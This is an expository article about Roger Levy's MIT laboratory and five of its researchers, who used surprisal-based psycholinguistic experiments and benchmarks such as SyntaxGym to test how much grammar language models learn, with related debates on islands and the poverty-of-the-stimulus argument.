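# Roger Levy's students and the evaluation of language models

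## Surprisal, Levy's laboratory and the five researchers

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people understand and produce language. Roger Levy, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), works on its computational side. Between 2018 and 2023, he and five researchers he advised, Richard Futrell, Ethan Wilcox, Peng Qian, Jon Gauthier and Jennifer Hu, applied psycholinguistic methods to language models. They ran the models on closely matched sentences, like those psychologists give to human readers, and measured how strongly each model predicted each word. They wanted to know how much grammar a model learns from text alone.

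A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word piece, given the text so far. After "The cat sat on the", a good model gives a fair amount of probability to "mat" and "floor" and almost none to "of". The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive words.

Most of the experiments work with surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability in its context, measured in bits:

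surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, a word with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. Halving the probability adds one bit. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of its words' surprisals.

Engineers usually grade a language model by its perplexity, which is 2 raised to its mean surprisal in bits on text held out from training. A lower perplexity is better. A mean of 6 bits gives a perplexity of 2⁶ = 64, which means the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among 64 equally likely words.

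### From word probabilities to reading difficulty

Hale (2001) introduced surprisal to the study of reading in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, which received a Test-of-Time award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026. Hale's main example was a famous sentence, "the horse raced past the barn fell". Readers take "raced" as the main verb, and then can't fit "fell" into the sentence. The sentence makes sense only if it means "the horse that someone raced past the barn fell". Psycholinguists call the jump in difficulty at "fell" a garden-path effect.

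Hale wrote a small grammar, estimated the probabilities of its rules from 500 parsed sentences, and used a parser to compute the surprisal of each word. Surprisal was 5.9 bits at "fell" and no more than 1 bit at any earlier word. He then tried "the banker told about the buy-back resigned". The surprisal of "resigned" was 6.7 bits, compared with 5.9 when "who was" came before "told" and ruled out the wrong reading early. The difference is small, but it is in the right direction, since human readers also find the sentence harder without "who was".

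Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula from a different starting point. Suppose a reader keeps many possible structures for the sentence in mind at once, each with a probability. A new word eliminates some of them, and the reader has to shift probability onto the rest. Levy proposed that the word's difficulty is the size of that shift, calculated as relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

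A short proof shows that this equals surprisal. Suppose the structures compatible with "fell" hold 1/16 of the total probability before the word arrives. Afterwards they hold all of it, so each one's probability has grown by the same factor of 16. The relative entropy is the average logarithm of that growth, log₂ 16 = 4 bits. By definition, 1/16 was also the probability of "fell", so its surprisal is 4 bits too. The result holds only if nothing outside the sentence changes the reader's expectations at the same moment.

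What matters most for language models is a consequence that Levy called the "causal bottleneck". If the theory is right, the grammar in a reader's head affects the difficulty of a word only through the probability it gives that word. Two systems with the same word probabilities then make the same predictions about reading, however different they are inside. A neural network that contains no explicit grammar can therefore stand in for a parser like Hale's, and researchers can set its surprisals beside human reading times. (Wilcox and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, did this on a large scale.)

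If a network's inner workings make no difference to the predictions, a network whose surprisals fit human reading perfectly might still represent sentences quite differently from how people do.

### The laboratory and its members

Levy received his doctorate in linguistics from Stanford in 2005 under Christopher Manning and taught at the University of California, San Diego, from 2006. There, according to MIT's biography of him, he founded the world's first Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory. He moved to MIT in 2016 and now heads its laboratory of the same name. The laboratory studies how people process and acquire language, especially how they settle on a meaning when the words allow several. Its members combine computational models with experiments on people and analysis of large collections of text. Levy's term as Chair of the MIT Faculty runs from 2025 to 2027.

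The five had different working relationships with Levy. His *Curriculum Vitae* (May 2024) lists Futrell as a doctoral advisee who graduated from MIT in 2017, and then as a postdoctoral researcher until 2018, when he left for an assistant professorship in language science at the University of California, Irvine. It names no co-adviser. But Levy only arrived at MIT in 2016, so he can hardly have supervised most of Futrell's doctorate there. Edward Gibson, an MIT psycholinguist who wrote several papers with both men, probably had a large part in supervising it. When the language-model experiments began, Futrell was closer to a junior colleague than a student.

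Wilcox took his doctorate in linguistics at Harvard, not MIT, in 2022, with Levy and the Harvard linguist Kathryn Davidson as co-chairs. He then held a postdoctoral post at ETH Zürich. He is now an assistant professor of computational linguistics at Georgetown University, where he directs the research group PICoL, according to the group's *People* page.

Qian, Gauthier and Hu were Levy's doctoral students in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Qian graduated in 2022 and is a postdoctoral researcher in the Ullman Lab at Harvard, according to the Harvard Department of Psychology. Gauthier graduated in 2023; some of his work with Levy concerns the brain's response to speech. Hu also graduated in 2023. Her dissertation, according to her CV, was titled "Neural language models and human linguistic knowledge", which also describes much of the five researchers' work together. After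 a fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute, she became an assistant professor of cognitive science and computer science at Johns Hopkins University, where, according to MIT's *SQI Seminar Series* announcement, she directs the Group for Language and Intelligence.

### Subject-verb agreement before the Levy group

The experiments compare four kinds of model. An n-gram model estimates the next word from the previous n−1 words, using counts of short word sequences. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, with learned gates that control what stays in it. A recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, builds a tree of phrases as it generates the words, and is trained on sentences annotated with such trees. A Transformer, the design behind the GPT models, computes each prediction directly from the earlier words, with learned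 weights on each of them, instead of using a running summary.

The question of whether such models learn grammar was already in the air when Levy's group took it up. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, had turned it into a test with an example from the psychology of speech errors:

The keys to the cabinet ___

The verb must be "are" to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is "cabinet", which pulls towards "is". Linzen and colleagues call such a noun an attractor. The model passes the test if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". If it gives "are" 1/16 and "is" 1/64 (invented figures), the surprisals are 4 and 6 bits, and the model passes by 2 bits. It can pass even if neither word is its top guess. The two full sentences form a minimal pair, which means they are alike except for one change that makes one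 of them ungrammatical.

Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million examples of subject-verb agreement from Wikipedia. A small LSTM trained to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural was wrong 0.83% of the time, and an LSTM trained as an ordinary language model was wrong 6.78% of the time. These averages are less impressive than they look, because most sentences are easy and a network given only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time. On sentences with one attractor, even a Google language model with about a billion parameters chose the wrong verb 28.5% of the time. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word is not enough to teach a network this kind of grammar, and that networks need more direct instruction.

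Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen, overturned that conclusion about sixteen months later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained better-tuned LSTMs on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could get the verb right from meaning alone, because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To prevent this, they replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, producing strings like "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In Italian, the LSTM chose correctly in 92.1% of the original sentences and 85.5% of the nonsense ones, compared with 94.5% and 88.4% for Italian speakers. On the 2016 test sentences, their English model came close to the network trained directly on the task.

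The English evidence was thinner than the Italian. It rested on 41 original sentences in two constructions, with accuracies of 81.0% and, for nonsense, 74.1%. Still, the 2016 failure had evidently come from the particular models and not from next-word prediction as such. (Levy knew this work well: he was an external examiner of Gulordava's doctorate that year.)

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) gave its name to the method of testing a model on sentences that differ in only one grammatical feature and comparing the probabilities it gives them. Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 minimal pairs from templates instead of searching a corpus for hard cases. The pairs tested agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that need a negation earlier in the sentence. They compared the probabilities of the two whole sentences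 in each pair and asked people online to choose between the same sentences, so guessing would score 50%.

| Construction | Example pair | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with grammar training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs / laugh | 79% | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles / smile | 50% | 57% | 69% | 85% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims / swim | 50% | 50% | 57% | 85% |
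| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love / loves swims | 50% | 84% | 89% | 78% |
| Simple reflexive | The senators embarrassed themselves / herself | 50% | 83% | 86% | 96% |
| "Ever" with negation | No / Most students have ever lived here | 6% | 40% | 48% | 98% |

The "keys to the cabinet" type is the second row, and the LSTM scored barely above chance on it. Marvin and Linzen had used the same corpus and the same size of network as Gulordava and colleagues, so the sharp difference between the two studies' results comes mostly from the test. Marvin and Linzen thought their sentences were harder than those a small parsed corpus could supply. Later models do far better on English than these 2018 networks, but Kryvosheieva and Levy (2025), in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, found that agreement across a prepositional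 phrase was still challenging for multilingual Transformers in Swahili.

Marvin and Linzen also explained why perplexity could not serve this purpose. Ordinary text contains few hard sentences, so a model can greatly lower its perplexity by learning which words tend to occur together. They cited a comparison by Tran and colleagues in which a Transformer had slightly better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement. Among Marvin and Linzen's own models, accuracy mostly improved as perplexity fell, from 157.5 for the 5-gram model to 78.65 for the LSTM (one bit less surprisal per word) and 61.10 for the model with grammar training. Gulordava and colleagues likewise found that lower perplexity went with better agreement. Perplexity is therefore a fair rough guide to grammatical ability, but it can mislead about a particular pair of models, and it does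 not show which constructions a model gets wrong.

One weakness of targeted tests was that the choice of verbs could change the score. The LSTM's accuracy on simple agreement was 100% for "is" and "are" but only 60% for "swims". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) later tested a much larger set of verbs. Models still had trouble with agreement on unlikely verbs, but when they produced a verb, it was very likely to be in the correct form. How well the models did therefore depends on whether the aim is to measure their knowledge of the rule or the correctness of their output.

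The last row of the table shows a second weakness. "Most students" and "no students" differ in frequency for reasons unrelated to "ever", so the 5-gram model picked the wrong sentence 94% of the time. When Marvin and Linzen looked at the LSTM word by word, it seemed to distinguish the good sentence from the bad one at "ever" itself, but the difference was too small to offset the effect of the opening words, so the whole-sentence score hid what they were looking for.

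### What the Levy group added

Human reading times are also subject to many irrelevant influences, so psycholinguists have long written each test item in several versions and compared reading times at one critical region, the word or words where the theory predicts a difference. Levy's group compared surprisal in the same way. In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) describe their work as controlled psycholinguistic experimentation on networks.

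A variation on Hale's banker shows how it works. The critical region is "resigned", and the surprisals are invented.

| Version | Surprisal at "resigned" |
|---|---|
| The banker told the news resigned | 14 bits |
| The banker who was told the news resigned | 9 bits |
| The banker given the news resigned | 10 bits |
| The banker who was given the news resigned | 9 bits |

The first sentence invites the wrong reading because "told" can be a past tense, unlike "given" in the third. Leaving out "who was" raises the surprisal of "resigned" by 5 bits with "told" and 1 bit with "given". The shorter construction itself accounts for 1 bit, and the remaining 4 bits are the garden-path effect. The rarity of "resigned" does not affect this result, since the word is the same in all four sentences. All four are also grammatical, so a test of which sentence in a pair is grammatical could not measure this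 effect.

Parts of this design had been used before. Linzen and colleagues had compared probabilities at a single word, and Marvin and Linzen had built their agreement items with every combination of singular and plural nouns. But their main result was the percentage of pairs a model passed. The psycholinguistic version measures the size of an effect in bits and tests whether it disappears in the conditions where it should.

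The statistical methods also came from human experiments. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018), by Futrell, Wilcox, Takashi Morita and Levy, cites the standard literature on mixed-effects regression, which estimates an average effect while allowing the effect to be larger for some sentences than for others. Levy had co-written part of that literature, *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013). In experiments with people, the method has to account for variation among both readers and sentences. A trained language model normally gives the same surprisal every time it processes the same sentence, so for any one model only the sentences vary, and the regression tests whether an effect holds across them or comes from a few unusual ones.

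## Controlled tests of grammar by Futrell and Wilcox

In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the reader understands "what" as the thing the lion ate, even though "devoured" has no object after it. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty position after "devoured" the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Such a dependency is unusual for a language model to learn because one end of it has no word.

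In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) wrote each test sentence in four versions. The surprisals in this table are illustrative.

| | Version | Filler | Gap | Grammatical | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | no | no | yes | 20 bits |
| b | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | yes | no | no | 23 bits |
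| c | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise | no | yes | no | 27 bits |
| d | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise | yes | yes | yes | 22 bits |

A model that has learned the dependency should find an object more surprising after "what" than after "that", and a gap less surprising. Wilcox and his co-authors combined the two differences into one number, the wh-licensing interaction:

(S(b) − S(a)) − (S(d) − S(c))

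Here "what" adds 3 bits of surprisal when there is an object and removes 5 bits when there is a gap, so the interaction is 3 − (−5) = 8 bits. If "what" raised surprisal by the same amount in both cases, the interaction would be zero. They measured surprisal both directly after the gap and from the gap to the end of the clause.

They tested two LSTMs, a very large network from Google and the English network of Gulordava and colleagues, which was trained on about a tenth as much text. Both gave a clearly positive interaction for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition. A 5-gram model, whose predictions cannot depend on a filler more than four words back, gave an interaction of exactly zero. Adding up to a dozen words between filler and gap made little difference to the LSTMs. Their interaction fell significantly when the filler already belonged to an earlier gap,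 as in "I know what devoured at sunrise".

### Islands

Some parts of a sentence do not allow a gap that belongs to a filler outside them. The linguist John Ross described several in 1967 and named them islands. If a model has learned an island, "what" should barely make a gap inside it more predictable, and the interaction should shrink.

| Island | Example, with the forbidden gap | Google LSTM | Gulordava LSTM |
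|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-island | I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured ___ at the party | learned | partly |
| Adjunct | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed ___ on the shelf | learned | learned |
| Complex noun phrase | I know who the family bought the painting that depicted ___ last year | mostly | learned |
| Subject | I know who the painting by ___ fetched a high price at auction | not learned | not learned |

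"Learned" has a weak meaning here. Wilcox and colleagues counted an island as learned if the interaction was significantly smaller than in a similar sentence without the island, even though some interaction usually remained. They argued that people don't rule out every gap in an island either. The table uses "partly" for a network that also treated ordinary clauses beginning with "that" somewhat like islands.

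The networks' failure was clearest on subject islands. English allows a gap after "the painting by" when the painting is the object of "bought", but not when it is the subject of "fetched". The Google network accepted the gap in both places and the Gulordava network disfavored it in both, so neither had learned that the position of the phrase matters. The Google network was trained on ten times more data but was no more human-like overall.

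### Data and built-in syntax

In 2019 Futrell and colleagues tested whether networks carry forward information about what a sentence still needs. For example, a reader who has reached "As the doctor studied the textbook" knows that a main clause must follow. They used the same two LSTMs and added two small models, an ordinary LSTM and an RNNG. Both small models were trained on the same text, but the RNNG also received the phrase structure of every sentence.

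| Model | Training text | Main clause likelier after "as" | Penalty if it is missing | Garden-path effect | Uses verb transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google LSTM | about 800 million words | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gulordava LSTM | about 90 million words | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RNNG | about 1 million words, with structure | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Small LSTM | the same 1 million words | yes | no | yes, very small | no |

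The two main-clause results come from 23 items, each tested with and without "as" and with and without a main clause. All four models gave "the nurse walked into the office" a lower surprisal when the sentence had begun with "as". Only the Gulordava LSTM and the RNNG gave a significantly higher surprisal to the sentence ending after "textbook" when it had begun with "as". The other two had learned that "as" makes a main clause likely, but not that it requires one.

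The last two results come from 32 garden-path items such as "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". Readers first take the vet as the object of "scratched" and have to reinterpret the sentence at "took off". A comma after "scratched" prevents the mistake, so the effect is the extra surprisal at "took off" when the comma is absent. All four models showed this effect. It should be much smaller with "struggled" in place of "scratched", because "struggled" doesn't take an object. Only the two large LSTMs showed a significantly smaller effect with such verbs.

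The cleanest comparison is between the two small models, the RNNG and the small LSTM, because they were trained on the same text. In a further set of 29 items, with sentences like "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", the garden-path effect was 2.8 bits in the RNNG and 0.3 bits in the small LSTM. This difference must come from the RNNG's built-in structure. The structure did not help with transitivity, because a model has to learn separately for each verb whether it takes an object, and a million words contain few examples of most verbs. Futrell and his co-authors concluded that a model can get the broad outline of a sentence from either structure or large amounts of text, but needs a lot of text for details like transitivity.

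The Google LSTM's result does not fit this conclusion well. The network was trained on about nine times as much text as the Gulordava LSTM and still did not penalize the missing main clause. With only one network of each kind, the experiment can't show whether the type of text, the design or chance caused this failure.

Nor did the models behave just like people. Human readers have more trouble recovering from a wrong reading the longer they have held it. In another 32 items, a longer ambiguous stretch made the effect smaller in the Gulordava LSTM and the small LSTM, and made no significant difference in the other two. (Levy's group later reused many of the materials from these studies in a larger battery, SyntaxGym.)

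### The dispute over learnability

Island results matter to linguists because of Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Children hear plenty of sentences with fillers and gaps, but nobody tells them where a gap may not go, yet they respect some islands from about the age of three. If what they hear is not enough to teach them these restrictions, something in the children themselves must make up the difference, and many linguists think it is innate knowledge specific to language.

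In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) used language models to challenge the premise about what children hear. Neither an LSTM nor a Transformer has island constraints built in, so if one learns them from text, the text must contain enough information for a learner without innate syntax. They found that the models learned the basic dependency, its ability to span long distances and its limits, with weaker expectations for gaps inside islands. In the version published in *Linguistic Inquiry*, they present this as evidence against Chomsky's argument as it applies to this structure.

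The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the models really learned the constraint and that they did so from about as much language as a child hears. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

In *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, Chaves (2020) had already replied to two follow-up studies that Wilcox and colleagues published in 2019. Chaves argued that the networks learned the dependency and its islands "only very imperfectly" and had probably picked up surface patterns in the text instead of an abstract rule.

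Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022) chose harder sentences in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*. In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", the gap after "talking to" is inside an island. This gap, called a parasitic gap, is acceptable only because there is a second gap after "annoy". Filling the second gap, as in "is going to annoy you soon", makes the sentence ungrammatical. Across-the-board movement similarly requires a gap in both halves joined by "and", as in "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" These sentences are rare, so a model that had learned only common patterns should fail on them.

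By one measure, GPT-2 failed, preferring the grammatical continuation in only 5.6% of the parasitic-gap items. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, reproduced that figure but attributed some of the failure to the test sentences. For example, "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to". They removed such items and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write ten new ones like "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon".

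| GPT-2 on parasitic gaps | Items | Prefers the gap after "who" | Positive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Without the ambiguous ones | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| New sentences | 10 | 60% | 80% |

Ten sentences are too few to settle the question, and the 60% was not statistically significant. The gap between the last two columns is more important. The final column is the wh-licensing interaction with its terms reordered, and by that measure GPT-2 was right more than half the time even on the original sentences. The stricter measure compares the surprisal of "you" with that of "soon". These are different words, and "you" is very common, so the model can fail for reasons that have little to do with gaps. The choice of words may also explain some of the improvement on the new sentences, which have a name such as "Anna" where the original example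 has "you".

Lan and his co-authors can fairly reply that a speaker who knows the rule rejects the ungrammatical sentence, and that a positive interaction in 69% of items is not very impressive. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) applied the strict measure to eight models. Only LLaMA-3.2-3B usually gave the grammatical version a higher probability. It was trained on about 9 trillion tokens of text, roughly what a child hearing 30,000 words a day would hear in 820,000 years.

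Large models have since become good at these sentences. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 was nearly perfect on parasitic gaps in English and did well in Norwegian. This rebuts the suspicion that such networks can't represent the pattern at all, but we can infer little from it about children, who learn the pattern from a tiny fraction of the text.

### Learning from as much language as a child hears

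Wilcox has since helped run the test at a more realistic scale. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, their estimate of what a child hears by the age of five. They also trained some on 100 million words. A model was correct on a minimal pair if it gave the grammatical sentence lower perplexity than the other, so guessing would score 50%.

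On islands, small Transformers scored 68% after 10 million words, 72% after 50 million and 82% after 100 million. LSTMs did better at the two lower amounts, scoring 75% and 83%. These scores are well above chance, but a 5-gram model scored 58% after 10 million words, so part of the success requires no knowledge of islands. Children appear to learn faster. In one older study, their accuracy on complex noun phrases rose from 55% at ages three to four to 93% at ages four to five, though the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the benchmark.

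Yang and colleagues also gave a small Transformer a built-in bias towards syntactic structure, like the RNNG's. The bias improved its scores on general grammar tests but not on islands. They conclude that innate syntax is not the only route to these generalizations, and that learning as efficiently as a child requires biases beyond the ones they tried. This claim is more modest than the one from 2021, and the evidence supports it better.

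### One rule or several?

Besides questions, English filler-gap constructions include clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought") and topicalization ("These snacks, Mary bought"). Most linguists think a single mechanism underlies them all. A child who had this mechanism could learn about islands from questions and apply that knowledge to clefts, whereas a model that learned each construction separately would need many examples of each.

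The first evidence was discouraging. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020), in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, found that LSTM-type networks represented the existence of the dependency in a general way, but found no sign that constraints were shared. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, retrained the Gulordava LSTM with 864 extra sentences, half of them clefts and half similar sentences without a gap. The network still failed on topicalization, and it became less sensitive to islands in sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy". Even 864 sentences built around topicalization did not teach it that construction properly. However, the added sentences were a very small share of the training data, since the original text had about 3 million sentences.

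Howitt and colleagues also found a weakness in the interaction measure itself. Since it adds two effects together, a large one can hide a failure in the other. In the lion example, the 8 bits came from 3 and 5, but −1 and 9 would give the same score. Something similar happened with clefts, where the standard analysis indicated that the network had learned the island constraint, even though its surprisal without a gap was higher for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. Reporting the two effects separately is safer.

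All these studies use a network's output to infer what it has learned. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) instead changed the internal state of three Transformers from the open Pythia family, each with over a billion parameters. A model should predict a full stop after "I know who the man liked" and a word such as "him" after "I know that the man liked". They searched for a single direction in the network's internal activations that encoded this difference. When they copied the value along that direction from the first sentence into the second, the prediction moved from "him" towards the full stop.

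The crucial step was to apply a direction found with one construction to another. This worked across seven constructions, far better than on control sentences with no filler-gap dependency. So the models share mechanisms across constructions, though less uniformly than if they followed a single rule. Transfer was weaker when one sentence had "who" and the other "what", and poor between simple sentences and those with an embedded clause.

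Nair, one of the researchers on the cleft study, then helped repeat the experiment on a smaller model. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) followed a GPT-2-sized network as it learned from 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of twelve. By the end of training, there was substantial transfer between questions and topicalization. The effects were weak after 10 million words, whereas children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at about 18 months. The study did not test islands, so a model could still share the dependency across constructions without sharing its limits.

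### Impossible languages and linguistic theory

Chomsky and others have raised a different objection, that language models would learn a language no human could learn as easily as they learn a real one, and so reveal nothing about human language. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained GPT-2 on ordinary English and on versions of English scrambled by rule. In one version, everything after a random point in the sentence ran backwards. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily, as measured by its perplexity during training.

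Ziv and colleagues repeated the comparison in English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew with a different Transformer, and found that the scrambled version of a language was sometimes easier to learn than the original. The claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well therefore looks wrong for English, but their preferences probably do not match the line between human and impossible languages in general. Reversed sentences are also very unlike the differences that linguists most want to explain.

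In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Futrell and Mahowald see language models as working examples of how a learner can acquire grammar from use, with rules that hold to varying degrees. They reject both the idea that the models are irrelevant to linguistics and the idea that they make linguistic theory unnecessary.

Desai and Nair count the paper among those that question the need for innate, language-specific knowledge, and reply that the amount of data the models need suggests the opposite. Ziv and his co-authors make a more basic objection to Steven Piantadosi's bolder proposal that language models are themselves a better theory of human language than anything in Chomsky's tradition. They note that Wilcox and Mahowald have stopped short of endorsing that proposal. Their objection is that people can tell that "The keys to the cabinet is on the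 table" is wrong, although it is a likely mistake, and that "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, although hardly anyone would say it, while a language model supplies only a probability. Wilcox and colleagues had accepted this limit in 2018, when they said they were measuring the statistical link between fillers and gaps, not sorting sentences into good and bad. Boguraev and colleagues, including Mahowald, add that the line between good and bad sentences may not be so sharp in people either, since human judgments vary and nearly every theory of syntax has exceptions.

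## SyntaxGym and the choice between probabilities and prompts

The early studies each tested a few constructions on a few models. The results were hard to compare because the models had mostly been trained on different texts. For *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), Hu, Gauthier and colleagues gathered 33 existing tests, wrote one more, and ran all 34 on models they had trained on the same text.

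Each test, or suite, typically has 20 to 30 items, and each item is a sentence in several versions. One suite uses garden-path sentences like these (the surprisals are invented):

| | Version | Surprisal at "found" |
|---|---|---|
| A | The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home | 14 bits |
| B | The child forgotten in the chaos found her way back home | 9 bits |
| C | The child who was kicked in the chaos found her way back home | 10 bits |
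| D | The child who was forgotten in the chaos found her way back home | 8 bits |

As in the banker example, A suggests a wrong reading, here that the child did the kicking, and either "forgotten" or "who was" prevents it. A model passes the item only if "found" is less surprising in both B and C than in A, and the difference between C and D (here 2 bits) is smaller than the difference between A and B (here 5 bits). The last condition rules out a model that gives "found" a low probability after "kicked" whether or not the sentence is ambiguous. If C were 13 bits, both differences would be 5 bits and the model would fail.

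A model's accuracy on a suite is the share of items it passes, and its Syntactic Generalization (SG) score is its mean accuracy over the 34 suites. Guessing would give about 25% overall and less on this suite. Pass-or-fail marking discards the size of each effect, which the earlier experiments measured in bits, but gives a single number for comparing models.

The suites fall into six groups. The last column below gives the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 31 of the suites, as listed in the *Metric Card for SyntaxGym* from cpllab, the account name of Levy's laboratory.

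| Group | What the model must get right | GPT-2, lowest to highest suite |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The verb matches its subject in number | 63–79% |
| Licensing | "Ever", "any" and pronouns like "herself" have the earlier word they need | 16–100% |
| Garden-path effects | A word that overturns the first reading is surprising | 75–100% |
| Gross syntactic expectation | An opening clause with "as" or "while" needs a main clause | 100% |
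| Center embedding | Nested clauses have their verbs in the right order | 86–93% |
| Long-distance dependencies | Fillers match gaps, and clefts have the right ending | 0–100% |

An average score can mislead when the results behind it differ widely. When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the reflexive pronoun, GPT-2 passed 79% of the masculine items but only 21% of the feminine ones. The grammatical rule is the same for both, so much of the gap must come from something other than grammar, perhaps how common each pronoun is.

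### Perplexity, design and data

Hu and her co-authors trained five types of model on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of news text, which made 20 combinations. The types were an LSTM, a variant of it with a bias towards nested phrases, an RNNG, a Transformer with GPT-2's design, and a 5-gram model. They also tested five ready-made models.

Perplexity was a poor predictor of SG score. The RNNG had worse perplexity than the LSTM at all four data sizes (69.6 against 57.1 at the largest), but its SG scores were clearly higher on average. One model with built-in structure matched the SG score of a plain sequence model trained on about 100 times as much text.

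The design of the model also mattered more than the amount of data. In a regression predicting accuracy from both, leaving out design hurt the fit more than leaving out data size, by 7 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit. That margin is modest, and the result applies only to datasets of 1 to 42 million tokens. Even within that range, the amount of data mattered a great deal for the GPT-2 design, which had the lowest scores of any neural model on the two smaller datasets and the highest on the two larger ones.

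Hu and her co-authors acknowledge another problem with the GPT-2 results. These models split words into pieces, using a list of pieces from OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on far more text. With whole words instead, perplexity stayed good but the SG score fell sharply. Leaving the GPT-2 models out of the regression did not change its main result.

The suites also cover only part of English grammar. Hu and her co-authors checked them against an introductory syntax textbook and found that they touched on 16 of its 47 phenomena.

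In *Composition, Attention, or Both?*, Yoshida and Oseki (2022) used the suites for a more controlled comparison. They trained models with about 16.6 million parameters each on the same 42 million tokens.

| SG score | Words only | Words and phrase structure | Also merges each finished phrase into one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-based | 56.6% | 72.5% | 81.1% (RNNG) |
| Transformer-based | 48.1% | 75.4% | 83.8% |

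The full-sized GPT-2, which has seven times as many parameters as the best of these models and was trained on 250 times as much text, scored 80.8%. Explicit structure can therefore make up for a large shortage of data, at least on these tests. The Transformer in the middle column uses a design published by Qian and colleagues in 2021 that generates phrase structure along with the words. Qian also tried to guide the Transformer by restricting one attention head to the phrase under construction and another to the material outside it. That version scored 74.8%.

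### The platform and other benchmarks

Testing a model this way required someone who could both design a psycholinguistic experiment and run a neural network. *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) separated the two jobs. Its website let a linguist write a test suite in a browser and an engineer submit a model in a software container that anyone could run. The site then tested every model on every suite.

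SyntaxGym uses a standard format for test suites and models. A suite divides each sentence into regions, such as the subject and the main verb, and specifies which regions should have higher surprisal in which versions of the sentence. Each model has to supply the same three functions, which split text into tokens, return each token's surprisal and identify unknown words. Before this, even two studies of the same model could get different results because they had split the text differently.

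The laboratory archived the software's core package, cpllab's *SyntaxGym Core*, in February 2024 and no longer supports it. The suites remain available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where Gauthier posted them as the MIT Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory's *syntaxgym* dataset. A companion tool there can score compatible models.

Also in 2020, Alex Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sentence patterns with 1,000 pairs each, according to *RuBLiMP* (2024), which applies the idea to Russian. As in Marvin and Linzen's test, a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total probability. SyntaxGym compares only the critical region, so an unusual opening word can't decide the result, and it often requires several inequalities to hold at once. BLiMP has the advantage of size, because a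 program fills in its templates. Gauthier and colleagues thought the two complemented each other, since phenomena such as garden paths depend on details of meaning that are hard to put in a template.

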